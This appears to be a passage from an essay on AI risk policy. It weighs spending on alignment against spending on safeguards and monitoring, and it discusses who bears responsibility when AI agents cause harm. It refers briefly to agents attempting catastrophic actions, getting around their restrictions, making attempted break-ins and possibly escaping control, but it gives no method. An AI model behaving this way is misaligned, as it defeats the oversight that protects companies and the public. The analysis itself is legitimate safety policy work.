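Even for a single danger, the best use of money depends on how capable the agents are. Suppose a company's agent has a 20% chance of attempting something catastrophic and the company has a 10% chance of failing to stop it, so the overall risk is 2%. A grant could reduce either chance by five percentage points. It would lower the risk to 1.5% (15% × 10%) if spent on alignment, or to 1% (20% × 5%) if spent on the company's safeguards. Now suppose a stronger agent would get past the safeguards 80% of the time, so the risk is 16%. The grant would lower this to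 12% if spent on alignment, but only to 15% if spent on safeguards.

Evidence about what each approach achieves for its cost would help. OpenAI greatly reduced attempted break-ins by changing how it ran a model, and Anthropic's newer models misbehaved much less than an older one in a simulation. The tests were too different to compare directly, and neither company published the cost. If money spent on better isolation and monitoring repeatedly prevented more incidents than the same amount spent on alignment training, that would favour the sociotechnical account for agents as capable as those tested.

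The same problem arises in law. A government worried mainly about misaligned models might require tests before release, while one worried about institutions might inspect how companies handle alarms. Neither measure would do much about passive loss of control across a whole economy. Chin thinks much of the work on that danger has to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

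### Who is responsible?

An AI agent cannot pay compensation or resign, so responsibility for what it does falls on people, and the dispute is over which ones. An agent-centred explanation draws attention to the developers who trained the agent, while a sociotechnical one also includes the executives who set the deadlines and the regulators who accepted them. Kroll and colleagues object that many technical approaches to safety shift responsibility to front-line developers and users. Calling a model "rogue" could also shift responsibility away from the company if it makes an attack sound like something that happened to the company.

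Records of what people knew and could do would help divide the blame. On-call staff at OpenAI bear more responsibility for letting the test run if they understood the alert and had clear authority to stop it. Their managers bear more if they had discouraged staff from stopping tests. The developers bear less if careful tests could not have revealed the agents' tendencies, but that defence is difficult because OpenAI had seen agents get around their restrictions in May.

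Evidence cannot settle the whole question, because two people who agree on every cause of the attack could still disagree about who should pay for the damage. A country may decide that a company must pay for any damage its agents do, even if nobody was careless, as many legal systems already require for unusually dangerous activities.

### What remains of the opposition

The two accounts hardly compete as explanations of past events. Most of the cases required both a machine failure and people who let it cause harm, and accepting one cause gives no reason to deny the other.

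The two kinds of explanation compete as forecasts. Much of the disagreement over funding and law depends on how well careful organizations can contain agents more capable than today's. If they can contain them well, a government gets good value from inspections, independent monitoring and people with the power to stop a test. If they cannot, the government may have to keep companies from building such agents until someone knows how to align them. The dispute over whether aligned AI would be enough to prevent catastrophe is separate, because people could give up their influence to agents that never try to escape.
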